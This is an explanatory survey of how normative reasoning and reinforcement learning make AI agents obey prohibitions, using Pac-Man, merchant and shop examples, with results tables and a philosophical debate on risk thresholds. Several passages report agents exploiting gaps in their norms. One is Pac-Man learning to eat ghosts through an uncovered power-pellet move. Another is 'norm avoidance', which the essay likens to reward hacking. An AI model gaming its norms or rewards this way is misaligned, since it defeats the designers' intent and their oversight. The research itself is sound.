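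To use the transfer rule, the designer has to rewrite every counts-as norm about actions, sometimes as three rules, and check that the resulting rules work as intended. The violation check can use the counts-as norms as they are, but the designer has to supply the defaults and the acts of entering a state. The two procedures can give different results when a permission covers only one way of doing a forbidden act. In the 2024 paper, Neufeld defines compliance by the violation check, which seems the better choice whenever an agent has obligations as well as prohibitions.

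### Removing actions and choosing the lesser evil

Pac-Man is a reinforcement learning agent, so it learns from rewards and penalties. In training, it learns to estimate the total reward it can expect from taking a given action in a given state. This estimate is called a Q-value. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and Pac-Man then picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value. In the grid example, it chooses the best of South, East and West, even if the 200 points for eating a ghost give North the highest Q-value.

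Sometimes every action is forbidden, and the supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. The version that goes with the transfer rule takes each action in turn and adds to the facts that Pac-Man ought to do it. This fact overrides any rule that prohibits the action, and the theorem prover's log shows which rules applied and which were defeated. The score is:

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

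The supervisor keeps the actions with the highest score, and Pac-Man chooses among them by Q-value. The calculation is simpler with the violation check: the supervisor counts the obligations each action would leave unmet and keeps the actions with the fewest, without running the prover again. Neufeld proves that this second method always finds the actions with the fewest violations. There is no such general proof for the score, because the score depends on how the designer wrote the rules.

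Counting broken norms gives the designer a crude way to make one norm matter more than another. In an "unfair" version of vegan Pac-Man, Neufeld added a second prohibition that covered only the blue ghost, so eating it broke two norms and eating the orange ghost broke one. Over 1,000 games, the average number of blue ghosts eaten per game fell from 0.023 to 0.002, while the average for orange ghosts rose from 0.020 to 0.034.

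The lesser-evil score also handles a problem similar to Forrester's gentle murder. Neufeld added the norm that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, he must do so while standing still. In one recorded position, a scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man and another was round the corner to the northwest. Under the vegan norm alone, stopping, going east and going west were equally bad. With the new norm, moving broke two norms and stopping broke one, so the supervisor returned only Stop. This result doesn't require concluding that Pac-Man ought to eat a ghost.

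### Vegan and vegetarian Pac-Man in the full maze

Neufeld and colleagues tested the transfer rule in a maze of 20 by 11 cells, with 97 food pellets and two ghosts that moved at random. They used a "safe" agent that had learned to avoid all ghosts, scared or not, and a "hungry" agent that had learned to eat scared ones. "Vegetarian" Pac-Man may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. Each row of the table covers 100 games.

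| Agent and norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1189.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1193.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry, vegetarian, with danger norm | 87% | 1336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

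The hungry agent is the better test of the vegan norm, since the safe agent hardly ate ghosts even without it. Under the norm, the hungry agent ate no ghosts and won no fewer games. Its score fell mainly because it no longer collected points for eating ghosts.

A hundred games are too few to show that the hungry vegan agent would never eat a ghost. When Neufeld ran 1,000 games for the dissertation, the agent ate 0.043 ghosts per game, or about one in every 23 games. According to the records, no allowed action was available in any of these cases. Neufeld also proves that this can happen only when Pac-Man has a scared ghost on each side in a corridor or corner, or one right beside it in a dead end. The supervisor checks only the next action, so it cannot steer Pac-Man away from such positions in advance.

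The vegetarian agent ate its one blue ghost in another way. The supervisor saves a violation report whenever it finds no allowed action, but it saved none for this ghost. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The game makes the ghost scared after Pac-Man moves but before it decides who eats whom. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the move did not count as eating under any counts-as norm.

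To prevent this, the researchers added a norm against "entering danger", with counts-as norms that identified the risky cells when a ghost was near. The agent then ate no blue ghosts in 100 games. This is weak evidence that the new norm helped, because in later runs of 1,000 games a better-trained agent ate none with or without it.

Neufeld also tested a stricter version of the norm, which forbade vegan Pac-Man to enter the power pellets' cells so that no ghost could ever become scared. Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. It had learned its Q-values without this norm and kept preferring moves that the supervisor then removed. Its next choice was sometimes to stop, and it could stay in place until a ghost caught it. When Neufeld extended the forbidden areas to whole regions that also contained food pellets, Pac-Man lost every game.

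### Benevolence and learning from violations

In these experiments only one step separates moving from the forbidden act. Neufeld also tested a longer chain in a miniature maze of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost and one power pellet. The norms do not forbid eating ghosts. They say:

- Pac-Man must be benevolent.
- Eating a person counts as not being benevolent.
- Eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person.

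The counts-as norms for moving near a scared ghost are the same as before. With transfer rules, the supervisor derives first that Pac-Man must not eat a person, then that it must not eat the ghost, and finally that it must not go north. The three norms above become seven rules in the dissertation. Pac-Man behaves exactly as it does under the vegan norm, which is the desired result, and the chain of derivations shows that the prohibition has to do with benevolence.

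In this small maze, removing forbidden actions badly damaged Pac-Man's play, since it often needed the moves that the supervisor took away. Neufeld's remedy was to bring the norms into training, a method called norm-guided reinforcement learning. Besides the ordinary reward for playing well, the agent receives a second one:

R(s, a) = −1 if taking action a in state s violates the norms, and 0 otherwise.

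The agent learns separate Q-values for each reward, one for the game and one for the norms. One version takes the actions with the best Q-value for the norms and picks the one among them with the best Q-value for the game. The other adds the two Q-values together with a weight. The size of the penalty does not affect which policies comply best, because changing it multiplies every policy's expected penalty by the same factor. After 9,000 training games, the two versions played identically in 1,000 test games, so the table reports them together.

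| Agent | Supervisor removes actions in the tests? | Games won | Average score | Ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0.000 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

Penalties alone cut the number of ghosts eaten to a sixth but did not stop Pac-Man from eating them. Training with penalties and then also removing forbidden actions gave the best result on nearly every measure. The single ghost eaten in the last row was another power-pellet accident.

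In the full maze the gain was smaller. The norm-guided agent ate 0.034 ghosts per game without the supervisor and 0.021 with it, while an ordinary agent with the supervisor ate 0.043. Neufeld thinks the norm-guided agent had probably learned to avoid some of the positions in which every action is forbidden. These figures come from the weighted version. In the version that puts the norms strictly first, Pac-Man learned to stay in its starting cell, where it could not violate any norms.

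The full maze also exposed a problem with how the agent learned to use permissions. When Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost, the supervisor stopped penalising it for doing so, but Pac-Man went on avoiding both ghosts. It estimated its Q-values from a few features of the situation, such as the number of scared ghosts nearby, and none of these features recorded a ghost's colour. Pac-Man therefore couldn't learn to treat the two ghosts differently, even though the theorem prover could distinguish them. Once Neufeld added colour to the features, Pac-Man ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones.

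#### Training without the forbidden actions

Neufeld also tried a more obvious method, removing the forbidden actions during training instead of penalising them. With the supervisor on, the resulting agent won 80.5% of its games in the miniature maze, but it ate 0.138 ghosts per game and the supervisor reported no violations. Pac-Man had learned to enter the power pellet's cell at the same time as the ghost. The counts-as norms did not cover this move, so a rare accident had become a reliable way to earn 200 points. After Neufeld forbade entering that cell, the supervised agent ate no ghosts and still won 81.2% of its games.

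The agent did worse when the supervisor was switched off after training. It had never tried the forbidden actions, so their Q-values were still at the starting value of zero. Whenever all the allowed actions had negative values, a forbidden one looked like the best choice.

### Counting violations

Giving every violation the same penalty of −1 causes problems with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once the agent has broken another obligation. The obligation to kill gently is an example. Neufeld demonstrates the problem with a "pacifist" merchant, which must keep out of dangerous areas but must negotiate if it is attacked in one. The merchant has to pass through one dangerous area to reach the market but can avoid another.

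The norm-guided merchant avoided the second area but fought in the first. It was already somewhere it should not have been, so it would receive the penalty whatever it did, and fighting let it keep its goods. Larger penalties for worse violations might have helped, but the designer would then have to work out how large each should be.

Neufeld's solution is to record how many violations each action involves and to use this number separately from the reward. The agent chooses in three steps:

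1. Keep the actions with the highest Q-value for the norms.
2. Among these, keep the actions with the fewest violations now.
3. Among these, choose the action with the highest Q-value for the game.

In the first dangerous area, fighting breaks two norms and unloading breaks one. The merchant now unloads its goods there and still avoids the second area. The violation check produces both the count and the penalty in the same run of the theorem prover, so counting requires no extra runs.

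The Q-value for the norms comes first because an action that breaks few norms now can lead to more violations later. Neufeld proves that the resulting policy minimises what the paper calls the expected count of violations over time, with later violations given less weight. But the formula adds at most one per step, however many norms the agent breaks in it, so the policy actually minimises the number of steps with a violation. Other things being equal, the agent will prefer one step that breaks five norms to two steps that break one norm each.

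## When several actions or conditions together make up the forbidden act

Many forbidden acts require a combination of actions or conditions, unlike Pac-Man eating a ghost with a single move or a clerk violating a patient's privacy by opening a single file. In the shoplifting example, taking an item and leaving without paying together count as stealing. Neither action is forbidden on its own, since shoppers routinely take items off shelves and anyone who finds nothing to buy leaves without paying. This is underdetermination, in which the rules forbid the higher-level act but do not determine which low-level action is forbidden.

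### What follows from the prohibition

Let A1 stand for taking the item, A2 for leaving without paying and B for stealing, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". (The norm here leaves out the manager's exception, and also the intent that most laws on theft require.)

1. A1 ∧ A2 counts as B.
2. B is forbidden, so O(¬B).
3. Whatever counts as B is forbidden too, so O(¬(A1 ∧ A2)).
4. This is the same as O(¬A1 ∨ ¬A2).

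The derivation doesn't forbid either part alone. In some acceptable worlds the shopper takes the item and pays, and in others the shopper leaves without taking or paying for anything. Taking the item and leaving without paying each happen in some acceptable world, so neither is forbidden. If the forbidden act has more parts, the formula is longer, and the agent has to omit at least one part.

The agent can comply with this prohibition in more than one way, just as it could meet the obligation to inform a patient's family by phone or letter. It also needs to know what it has already done, whereas with confidential files it only had to test each action on its own.

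In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, Claßen and Delgrande prove the same equivalence for actions that fall under two descriptions at once. For instance, a rule against closing a library door noisily leaves a reader free to close it quietly or not to close it. In standard deontic logic, O(¬A1 ∨ ¬A2) would follow even if taking were forbidden outright, just as "post it or burn it" follows from "post it", so the formula alone doesn't establish that the agent may choose. Claßen and Delgrande avoid this by calling something obligatory only if it covers all the best options and no others. In their logic, an obligation with an "or" therefore gives the agent a real choice.

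### When one part is a settled fact

Suppose the agent took a sandwich a minute ago and is now at the door. Taking the sandwich is a settled fact, so every option still open includes it. In any acceptable option, the agent therefore does not leave without paying. O(¬A2) now follows from O(¬A1 ∨ ¬A2), provided at least one acceptable option is left.

A1 must be settled as well as true. An agent that is going to take a sandwich but hasn't yet can still comply by leaving it on the shelf. Smith was in the same position in the gentle murder paradox, since he could still put the weapon down.

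The order of the parts makes no difference. Suppose a moving walkway is carrying a robot out of a shop, and it will pass one more shelf but no more tills. The robot cannot avoid leaving without paying, so it must not take anything from the shelf.

The agent cannot undo taking the sandwich, but it can put it back, and then it may leave. A workable norm must therefore apply only to items that the agent has taken and has neither paid for nor returned.

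### Which part is the context?

A transfer rule ends in a prohibition on one action, so a designer who writes one for theft has to pick a part. There are two candidates:

```
r1:    take, O(¬steal) ⇒O ¬leave_unpaid
r2:    leave_unpaid, O(¬steal) ⇒O ¬take
```

Rules r1 and r2 come from the same counts-as norm. In r1, taking is the context and leaving is the action, while r2 reverses these roles. A designer who writes only r1 has chosen to let the agent take anything and to restrict when it may leave. That choice is sensible for a shop, but a reader can't tell from r1 alone that the designer made a choice.

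The same thing happened with vegan Pac-Man. Its transfer rules list "scared" among the conditions, as if Pac-Man had no control over it. But the ghosts are scared because Pac-Man ate a power pellet, so it could also obey the norm by not eating power pellets.

The violation check rejects whichever part of the forbidden act comes last. When the agent considers taking the sandwich, the check derives no theft, so it allows the action. When the agent later considers leaving, the facts include that it took the sandwich, so the check finds a violation.

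### Three policies

A designer could forbid every part, only the part that completes the act, or any part after which the agent can no longer comply. The table applies these policies to an agent that has to leave a sandwich shop by closing time. The shop takes back sealed sandwiches but not opened ones.

| Action | Forbid every part | Forbid the completing part | Forbid parts that leave no compliant way on |
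|---|---|---|---|
| Take a sandwich, with money to pay | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Take a sandwich, with no money | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed, since the agent can put it back |
| Open the sandwich, with no money | Does not arise | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Leave with an unpaid sandwich | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Leave empty-handed without paying | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

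Forbidding every part of theft prevents theft, but it also prevents shopping. The agent can't buy a sandwich because it can't pick one up, and if it is already in a shop, it can't leave. Pac-Man did little better when Neufeld kept it away from the power pellets. Forbidding every part makes more sense when the parts have little use apart from the forbidden act.

Forbidding only the part that completes the act lets the agent take earlier steps that leave it with no permitted action it can perform. The agent with no money may open the sandwich, and at closing time every action it has left is either impossible or forbidden. The policy also fails when an earlier part causes the harm. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni gave their merchant a norm by which picking up wood counted as deforestation unless it was not yet carrying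 any. To get wood, the merchant first cuts down a tree and then picks up the wood. Once it had its one permitted piece, it still cut down another tree and left the wood on the ground, because the cutting itself earned a small reward. The researchers then had to add that cutting down a tree also counts as deforestation.

The remaining policy requires the agent to look ahead. It has to work backwards from the violations, mark every situation in which it can no longer avoid one, and refuse any action that leads to a marked situation. The agent needs a model of what its actions will do, which many learning agents don't have.

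Even with a perfect model, the agent may find a way to comply that nobody wants. If the shop never closes, the agent is allowed to open the sandwich after all, because it can comply by standing in the shop forever. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan saw something similar in the merchant game in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. The only road to the market ran through a dangerous area, and when the sole norm was to keep out of danger, the merchant walked in circles near its home until time ran out.

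Of the three, I expect most designers to want something close to looking ahead, with a deadline or goal that rules out endless waiting.

### Forbidden sequences and forbidden subtasks

Logicians have disagreed over what it means to refrain from a sequence, such as taking an item and then leaving without paying. In John-Jules Meyer's 1988 account, an agent refrains by doing something other than the first action, or by doing the first and then something other than the second. This applies the "or" formula to actions in sequence. Heinrich Wansing proposed in 2004 that refraining from a sequence means refraining from all its parts, so forbidding the sequence amounts to forbidding every part. Jan Broersen objected that this is too strong in many contexts. It is too strong in the shop example, where it would forbid taking an item even if the agent then paid for it.

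Claßen and Delgrande build such norms into a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. They work in the situation calculus, a logic in which each situation is the history of actions that led to it. Their method uses the norms to assign a cost to each action, and the planner searches for the plan with the lowest total cost. In one example, an agent has a duty to help its neighbours and to tell them beforehand. Telling them and then helping has a cost of 0, not telling them has a cost of 1, and telling them but then not helping has a cost of 2.

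The penalty for the second action depends on whether the agent has just done the first, so the method adds a fact that records this. In this form, the theft norm would assign a penalty of 1 to leaving without paying immediately after taking an item, and no penalty to either action otherwise. But the record only goes back one action, so a thief who takes a sandwich, checks the time and then walks out would get no penalty. A designer could add a longer-lasting fact, such as "carrying an unpaid item", and penalize leaving while that fact is true.

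Other planners break a large task into subtasks until they reach actions. Some tasks can be done by any of several methods, such as travelling by train or by plane. Others need all their subtasks; flying, for example, requires buying a ticket and going to the airport. An agent forbidden to travel must avoid both the train and the plane, but an agent forbidden to fly only has to leave out one of the steps, so it may still buy a ticket or go to the airport, but not both.

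Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, define prohibitions that hold only within a given task. Their example forbids being in London while travelling somewhere else. An agent that goes from Aberdeen to Paris through London breaks the norm, but it is allowed to be in London for other reasons. Because the planner has the whole route, it can reject the plan before the agent acts on it. Their formula is a little too broad, since it also seems to forbid trips that end in London.

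Their purpose is to let a newcomer work out the norms from what others avoid doing. A newcomer watching honest shoppers would see them take items and, when they take nothing, leave without paying, so it would rule out a prohibition on either act alone. It could still suspect that being outside with an unpaid item is forbidden, if its description of the world includes payment and it knows that walking out is one way to get a sandwich home.

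### Norms over a whole history

A norm can also be a condition on the agent's entire history, or trace. Neufeld and colleagues write such norms in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Stop when the light is red" becomes "always, if the light is red, the agent stops", which is true of exactly the traces that obey the norm.

Their program derives such formulas from a normative system. It goes through every combination of the labels that describe a state, uses a theorem prover to find the combinations that violate the norms, and requires that the labels in a bad combination never all hold together. If "outside the shop" and "carrying an unpaid item" form a bad combination, the agent must never be in both conditions at once. The formula doesn't specify how the agent should avoid this. The number of combinations doubles with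 each added label, so twenty labels give about a million, but the program checks them only once, before training.

A formula of this kind is either true or false of a trace, which is a problem when the agent cannot avoid every violation. The pacifist merchant obeys both its norms as long as it never enters danger, so the formula for full compliance reduces to "never be in danger". The duty to negotiate when in danger no longer has any effect, and the merchant can't leave home. When the researchers removed the main norm and kept only the duty to negotiate, the best route ran through both dangerous areas.

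### Restraining bolts

A designer can penalise the completed violation and let the agent learn at which point to stop, instead of deriving which action is forbidden. This idea grew out of the restraining bolt, a method introduced by Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues in 2019 that gives a learning agent extra reward whenever its history satisfies a given formula.

This works badly for conditional norms, because an agent complies with "if there are pedestrians at the crossing, stop" whenever there are no pedestrians. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a short account by two of the researchers, uses this example to explain why an agent might drag out its task to collect more reward.

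*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) describes a case in which no reward for compliance produces the intended behavior. A merchant under attack can fight its way out and go to market, passing a tree it must not cut. It earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it delivers, and a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay. The merchant will leave the tree alone only if the reward for compliance exceeds 103.1 points per step. But if the reward is above 60.0, the merchant earns more by staying where it is and repeatedly failing to escape, because it collects points for not cutting trees.

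Their normative restraining bolts give nothing for compliance and subtract points for each violation. For the theft norm, the violation would be:

```
eventually (take and (not settled until leave))
```

Here "settled" means that the agent has paid for the item or put it back. A standard procedure turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of how far the violation has got:

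1. It starts in the state "nothing owed". If the agent takes an item, it moves to "owed".
2. If the agent then pays or puts the item back, it returns to "nothing owed".
3. If the agent leaves while the state is "owed", it imposes the penalty and starts again.

The agent sees both the automaton's state and the shop's, so it can learn that leaving is penalized in one case but not the other. The automaton thus records the settled fact, and unlike the planner's record, this one lasts as long as necessary.

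Suppose a sandwich is worth 10 points to the agent and costs 6, and the penalty for stealing is 50. Buying the sandwich brings 4 points, stealing it loses 40 and leaving empty-handed brings 0. An agent with money learns to take the sandwich and pay, and one without money learns not to open it. If the penalty were only 5, stealing would bring 5 points and the agent would learn to steal. The method's success therefore depends on the size of the penalties, which the researchers at first found by trial and error.

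#### Ranking the norms

In the ordered version of 2025, the designer ranks the norms, and the program computes the smallest penalties that make the agent put each norm ahead of lower-ranked norms and its own rewards. Neufeld and colleagues prove that an agent with an optimal policy under these penalties minimises the expected violations of the top norm, then of the next one, and so on, with less weight given to violations that happen later. Each norm has its own count, so a step that breaks two norms counts against both.

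The table shows the merchant's results from both papers. The merchant trained for 5,000 games in each case, or 10,000 for the ranked pair of norms.

| Norms | Penalties set by hand (2024) | Penalties computed (2025) | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of danger; if attacked there, unload | 5 and 120 | 2.9 and 67.7 | Unloads in the first dangerous area, which it cannot avoid, and keeps out of the second |
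| Reach the market before sunset | 50 | – | Takes a shorter and less profitable route |
| Reach the market before sunset; ranked lower, keep out of danger | – | 15.5 and 57.5 | Crosses the first dangerous area and avoids the second |
| Cut down no tree, except when carrying no wood | 100 | 88.1 | Cuts down one tree |

The sunset norm shows the advantage of penalising whole histories. No single step makes the merchant late, so a supervisor that checks one move at a time would detect no violation until it was too late to reach the market. The learning agent changes its route near the start. When the sunset norm is ranked above the danger norm, the agent also stops circling near its home.

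Even on a small map, the computation for the two ranked norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

#### Larger games

The merchant learns from a table with an entry for every action in every state, and each added norm multiplies the number of states. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaces the table with neural networks and returns to Pac-Man, using a maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. It compares two standard learning methods: DQN, in which a network estimates the Q-values, and PPO, which adjusts the agent's policy directly.

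Besides the vegan norm, they used a "hungry" norm that requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. Pac-Man violates this norm if it reaches 100 points without having eaten a ghost, though neither condition is a violation by itself. Each row of the table averages the results of 20 separately trained agents, which played 10,000 games each.

| Norms | Method | Hungry violations per game | Vegan violations per game | Games won |
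|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.647 | 3.712 | 84.2% |
| None | PPO | 0.727 | 3.644 | 85.2% |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.121 | – | 82.4% |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | – | 83.2% |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18.1% |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 0.036 | 1.032 | 81.7% |

The first two rows show how often agents trained without norms would have broken them. The hungry norm took priority over the vegan one, so the ideal agent would eat exactly one ghost per game. PPO came close to this. DQN mostly failed to eat in time and lost more than four in five games.

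The game was too large for computing exact penalties, so the researchers searched for good ones by trying 100 combinations for each set of norms. They also dropped strict ranking. If a self-driving car's top norm is to avoid collisions, and every trip carries some small risk of one, a car that ranks its norms strictly will never drive. They instead scored each combination of penalties so that a norm counted ten times as much as one ranked just below it. A large improvement on a lower norm could then make up for a slight loss on a higher one.

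Penalising only the completed violation can delay the penalty until long after the step the agent should have avoided. When the agents were trained on images of the game instead of a list of its features, training failed for the combinations of the hungry and vegan norms. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay, because Pac-Man has to connect a penalty at 100 points with a ghost it left alone much earlier, while the vegan norm penalises it for eating any ghost.

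A learning agent may also find a way to get around the automaton. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward without doing what the designer intended. In the sandwich shop, an agent might eat the sandwich and put the wrapper back on the shelf. If the event-labelling program records this as a return, the automaton goes back to "nothing owed" and the agent can leave without a penalty.

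## When the agent cannot tell whether its action will amount to the forbidden act

In the sandwich shop, whether taking the sandwich would become theft depended on the agent's own later choices, but in other cases it depends on something outside the agent's control. When Pac-Man moves, the ghost moves too, so whether going north amounts to eating a ghost depends on where the ghost goes. This is a second form of underdetermination. The rules forbid eating ghosts, but when the agent chooses a move, it lacks the information to tell which move amounts to eating one.

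### The cautious rule and its cost

Neufeld and colleagues adopted what they call a "cautious" model, in which Pac-Man treats a norm as violated if his action "could reasonably lead to him violating a norm". The definition of range therefore includes an extra cell. The supervisor forbids any move that ends within one cell of a scared ghost, since the ghost could step into Pac-Man's cell.

Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (3,4), diagonally up and to the right. All four cells next to the ghost are open, and it moves into one of them at random.

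| Action | Pac-Man's cell afterwards | Steps from the ghost's present cell | Chance of eating the ghost | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | (2,4) | 1 | 1 in 4 | Forbidden |
| East | (3,3) | 1 | 1 in 4 | Forbidden |
| Stop | (2,3) | 2 | 0 | Allowed |
| South | (2,2) | 3 | 0 | Allowed |
| West | (1,3) | 3 | 0 | Allowed |

Going north would have been harmless three times out of four. If there is a food pellet at (2,4), Pac-Man gives up 10 points that it could probably have had without eating a ghost. The hungry agent could take such losses and still win most of its games. But a delivery robot that refused to enter any spot a pedestrian might step into would hardly move on a busy street.

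The counts-as norm also classifies going north in this position as eating a ghost, although the move usually doesn't lead to that, and nothing in the norm marks the classification as a precaution. This matters when every action is forbidden. The lesser-evil score counts rules, so a move that is certain to eat a ghost can score the same as one with a one-in-four chance of doing so. Pac-Man then chooses the move with the higher Q-value, which may well be the one that brings a certain 200 points.

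### Certainty, thresholds and weighing

In Pac-Man, the cautious rule forbids every move that the range norms identify as having any chance of eating a ghost. More generally, a rule against any risk would forbid almost every action. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that any action might break a promise one has forgotten, and that a court could never convict if it had to rule out every possibility of innocence. "Reasonably" presumably excludes such remote chances, but a program needs a numerical threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses proposals to ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities. This would let the agent act again, but someone would first have to set the threshold.

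At the other extreme, the agent could forbid only actions that are certain to amount to the forbidden act. Pac-Man could then go north or east. After three such moves, there would be a 58% chance that it had eaten a ghost, even though none of the moves was forbidden. Lee-Stronach objects in *Morality, Uncertainty* that such a prohibition would have no practical effect, because in real life nobody is ever quite certain that an act will violate it.

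A threshold lies between these extremes. The designer sets a limit, such as 10%, and the agent refuses any action whose chance of being the forbidden act is higher. Defeasible deontic logic has no probabilities, but a separate program can estimate the chance and add a fact when it exceeds the limit:

```
scared, north_risky, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬North
```

With a 10% limit on the chance of committing the forbidden act, Pac-Man may not go north or east. With a 30% limit, it may go in either direction unless the ghost is in a corridor with only two ways to go, where the chance rises to 50%.

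The last option is to weigh the risk against what the agent stands to gain. Under Huemer's formula, if an action that is certain to be a violation gives the agent a reason of weight W against it, then an action with probability p of being a violation gives a reason of weight p × W. Suppose eating a ghost carries a penalty of 100 points. Looking only one move ahead, a one-in-four chance of eating it means an expected penalty of 25 points, which outweighs the 10 points for a pellet. A one-in-twenty chance means an expected penalty of only 5, so the move is worth making. The designer must also decide whether the 200 points for eating the ghost count as a gain. If they do, going north at the one-in-four chance earns 60 points on average before the penalty, and only a penalty above 240 will keep Pac-Man away.

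Norm-guided learning resembles this method, but when the supervisor uses the cautious norms, the agent receives the full penalty of −1 for moving into range, even if the ghost walks away. To make the average penalty match the risk, the designer would have to penalise the agent only when Pac-Man eats a ghost.

If an agent weighs prohibitions against benefits, a large enough benefit can outweigh any prohibition, just as it could outweigh the penalty for stealing in the sandwich shop. Huemer accepts this. A supervisor that removes forbidden actions doesn't allow such trade-offs, so its designer has more reason to want a threshold.

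### The argument against thresholds

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) argues that thresholds lead to contradictory advice. *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney, 2018) sets out Jackson and Smith's main example. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. On the moral theory in question, he ought to shoot a skier who is trying to kill but must never shoot one who is unaware of the danger, and he can't tell which kind either skier is.

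Let the limit be 10%, and suppose each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent, independently of the other.

1. Shooting the first skier carries a 6% risk of killing an innocent person, so the marksman ought to do it.
2. Shooting the second also carries a 6% risk, so he ought to do that too.
3. The chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836.
4. Shooting both therefore carries a risk of 1 − 0.8836, or 11.6%, which is over the limit. So he ought not to shoot both.

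Changing the limit does not help, because two independent risks just below any limit will exceed it together.

It is sometimes reasonable to permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. In Huemer's example, a bomb-disposal expert can make a bomb safe by cutting either of two wires, but cutting both sets it off, so whether she may cut one depends on whether she has cut the other. The skier case is different because shooting one skier doesn't change what happens if the marksman shoots the other. Huemer's principle is that if each act is permissible whether or not one does the other, then doing both is permissible.

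Suppose a hospital's software agent selects records for a research study, and opening a file violates privacy if the patient has refused consent. For each file, the agent estimates a 6% chance of refusal. If the rule forbids any action with more than a 10% chance of violating privacy, the agent may open two files one after the other, but it may not open both with a single command, because the combined risk is about 12%. An agent that earned points for each file would learn to open them one at a time. By the twelfth file, it would more likely than not have violated at least one patient's privacy.

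### Replies to the argument

Several rules have been proposed in reply, and they treat the two files differently. The files in the table belong to different patients.

| Rule | Opening the files one at a time | Opening both with one command | What the agent must keep track of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for each action | Both allowed | Forbidden | The risk of each action |
| Limit on total risk | Second file forbidden | Forbidden | The total risk so far |
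| Limit for each person | Both allowed | Allowed | The total risk to each patient |
| Limit for each choice | Both allowed | Allowed if it could open them separately | Which choices it could make separately |
| Weighing | Allowed if the gain outweighs the risk | Allowed on the same terms | The value of a file and the cost of a violation |

#### Limiting the risk to each person

*Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch 2008) defends the threshold for prohibitions that rest on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to their own 6% chance of being wrongly killed. The 11.6% is the chance that at least one skier is innocent, and no single person bears that risk. The marksman may therefore shoot both.

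An agent could follow this as a rule by keeping a running total of the risk to each patient and refusing any action that would take a patient's total over 10%. If it opens two files that belong to the same patient, and the only doubt is whether that patient refused consent, the risk stays at 6%. But two independent 6% risks to one patient combine to 11.6%, and the original problem returns for that patient, as Huemer observes. The rule also requires a person who is wronged by the violation, so it would be hard to apply to the merchant's norm against deforestation.

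Huemer has a more serious objection. With a limit of 10%, compare two ways for a soldier to end a war:

- He shoots one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- He lets a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroys it, killing a million innocent people.

The rule forbids the shooting but allows the bombing, because each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of living in the chosen city. It would likewise allow the hospital's agent to publish one confidential file picked at random from ten. This would certainly violate somebody's privacy, but no patient's risk would exceed the limit. A designer could add a second limit on the expected number of victims, though this would again restrict the total risk across different people.

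#### Limiting the total risk

A limit on total risk is easy to program. The agent multiplies the chances that each of its acts was innocent and stops before the product falls below 0.9. After opening one file with a 6% risk, it may open another only if that file's risk is no more than about 4.3%.

Huemer objects that a limit on the total risk of punishing an innocent person would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose the limit is 10% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is at most 0.01%, a far stricter standard than any real court uses. After 1,054 convictions at that level, the total risk passes the limit and the courts have to stop. If each jury has its own limit instead, the standard of proof for a defendant depends on whom the jurors convicted before.

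The objection is weaker against a software agent than against a juror, since a hospital may have good reason to limit its privacy breaches over a year. But the agent would still refuse the last file of the year because of risks it took with other people's files. The limit would also have to cover all copies of the agent and persist after a restart, or the hospital could evade it by running the program twice.

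#### Judging each choice separately

Tarsney replies that a prohibition applies to each choice separately, and that the combined risk of several choices does not count against them. The marksman may shoot both skiers because he may shoot each one. If he is skilled enough to hit both with one bullet, Tarsney says he is still making two choices, since he could have spared either man.

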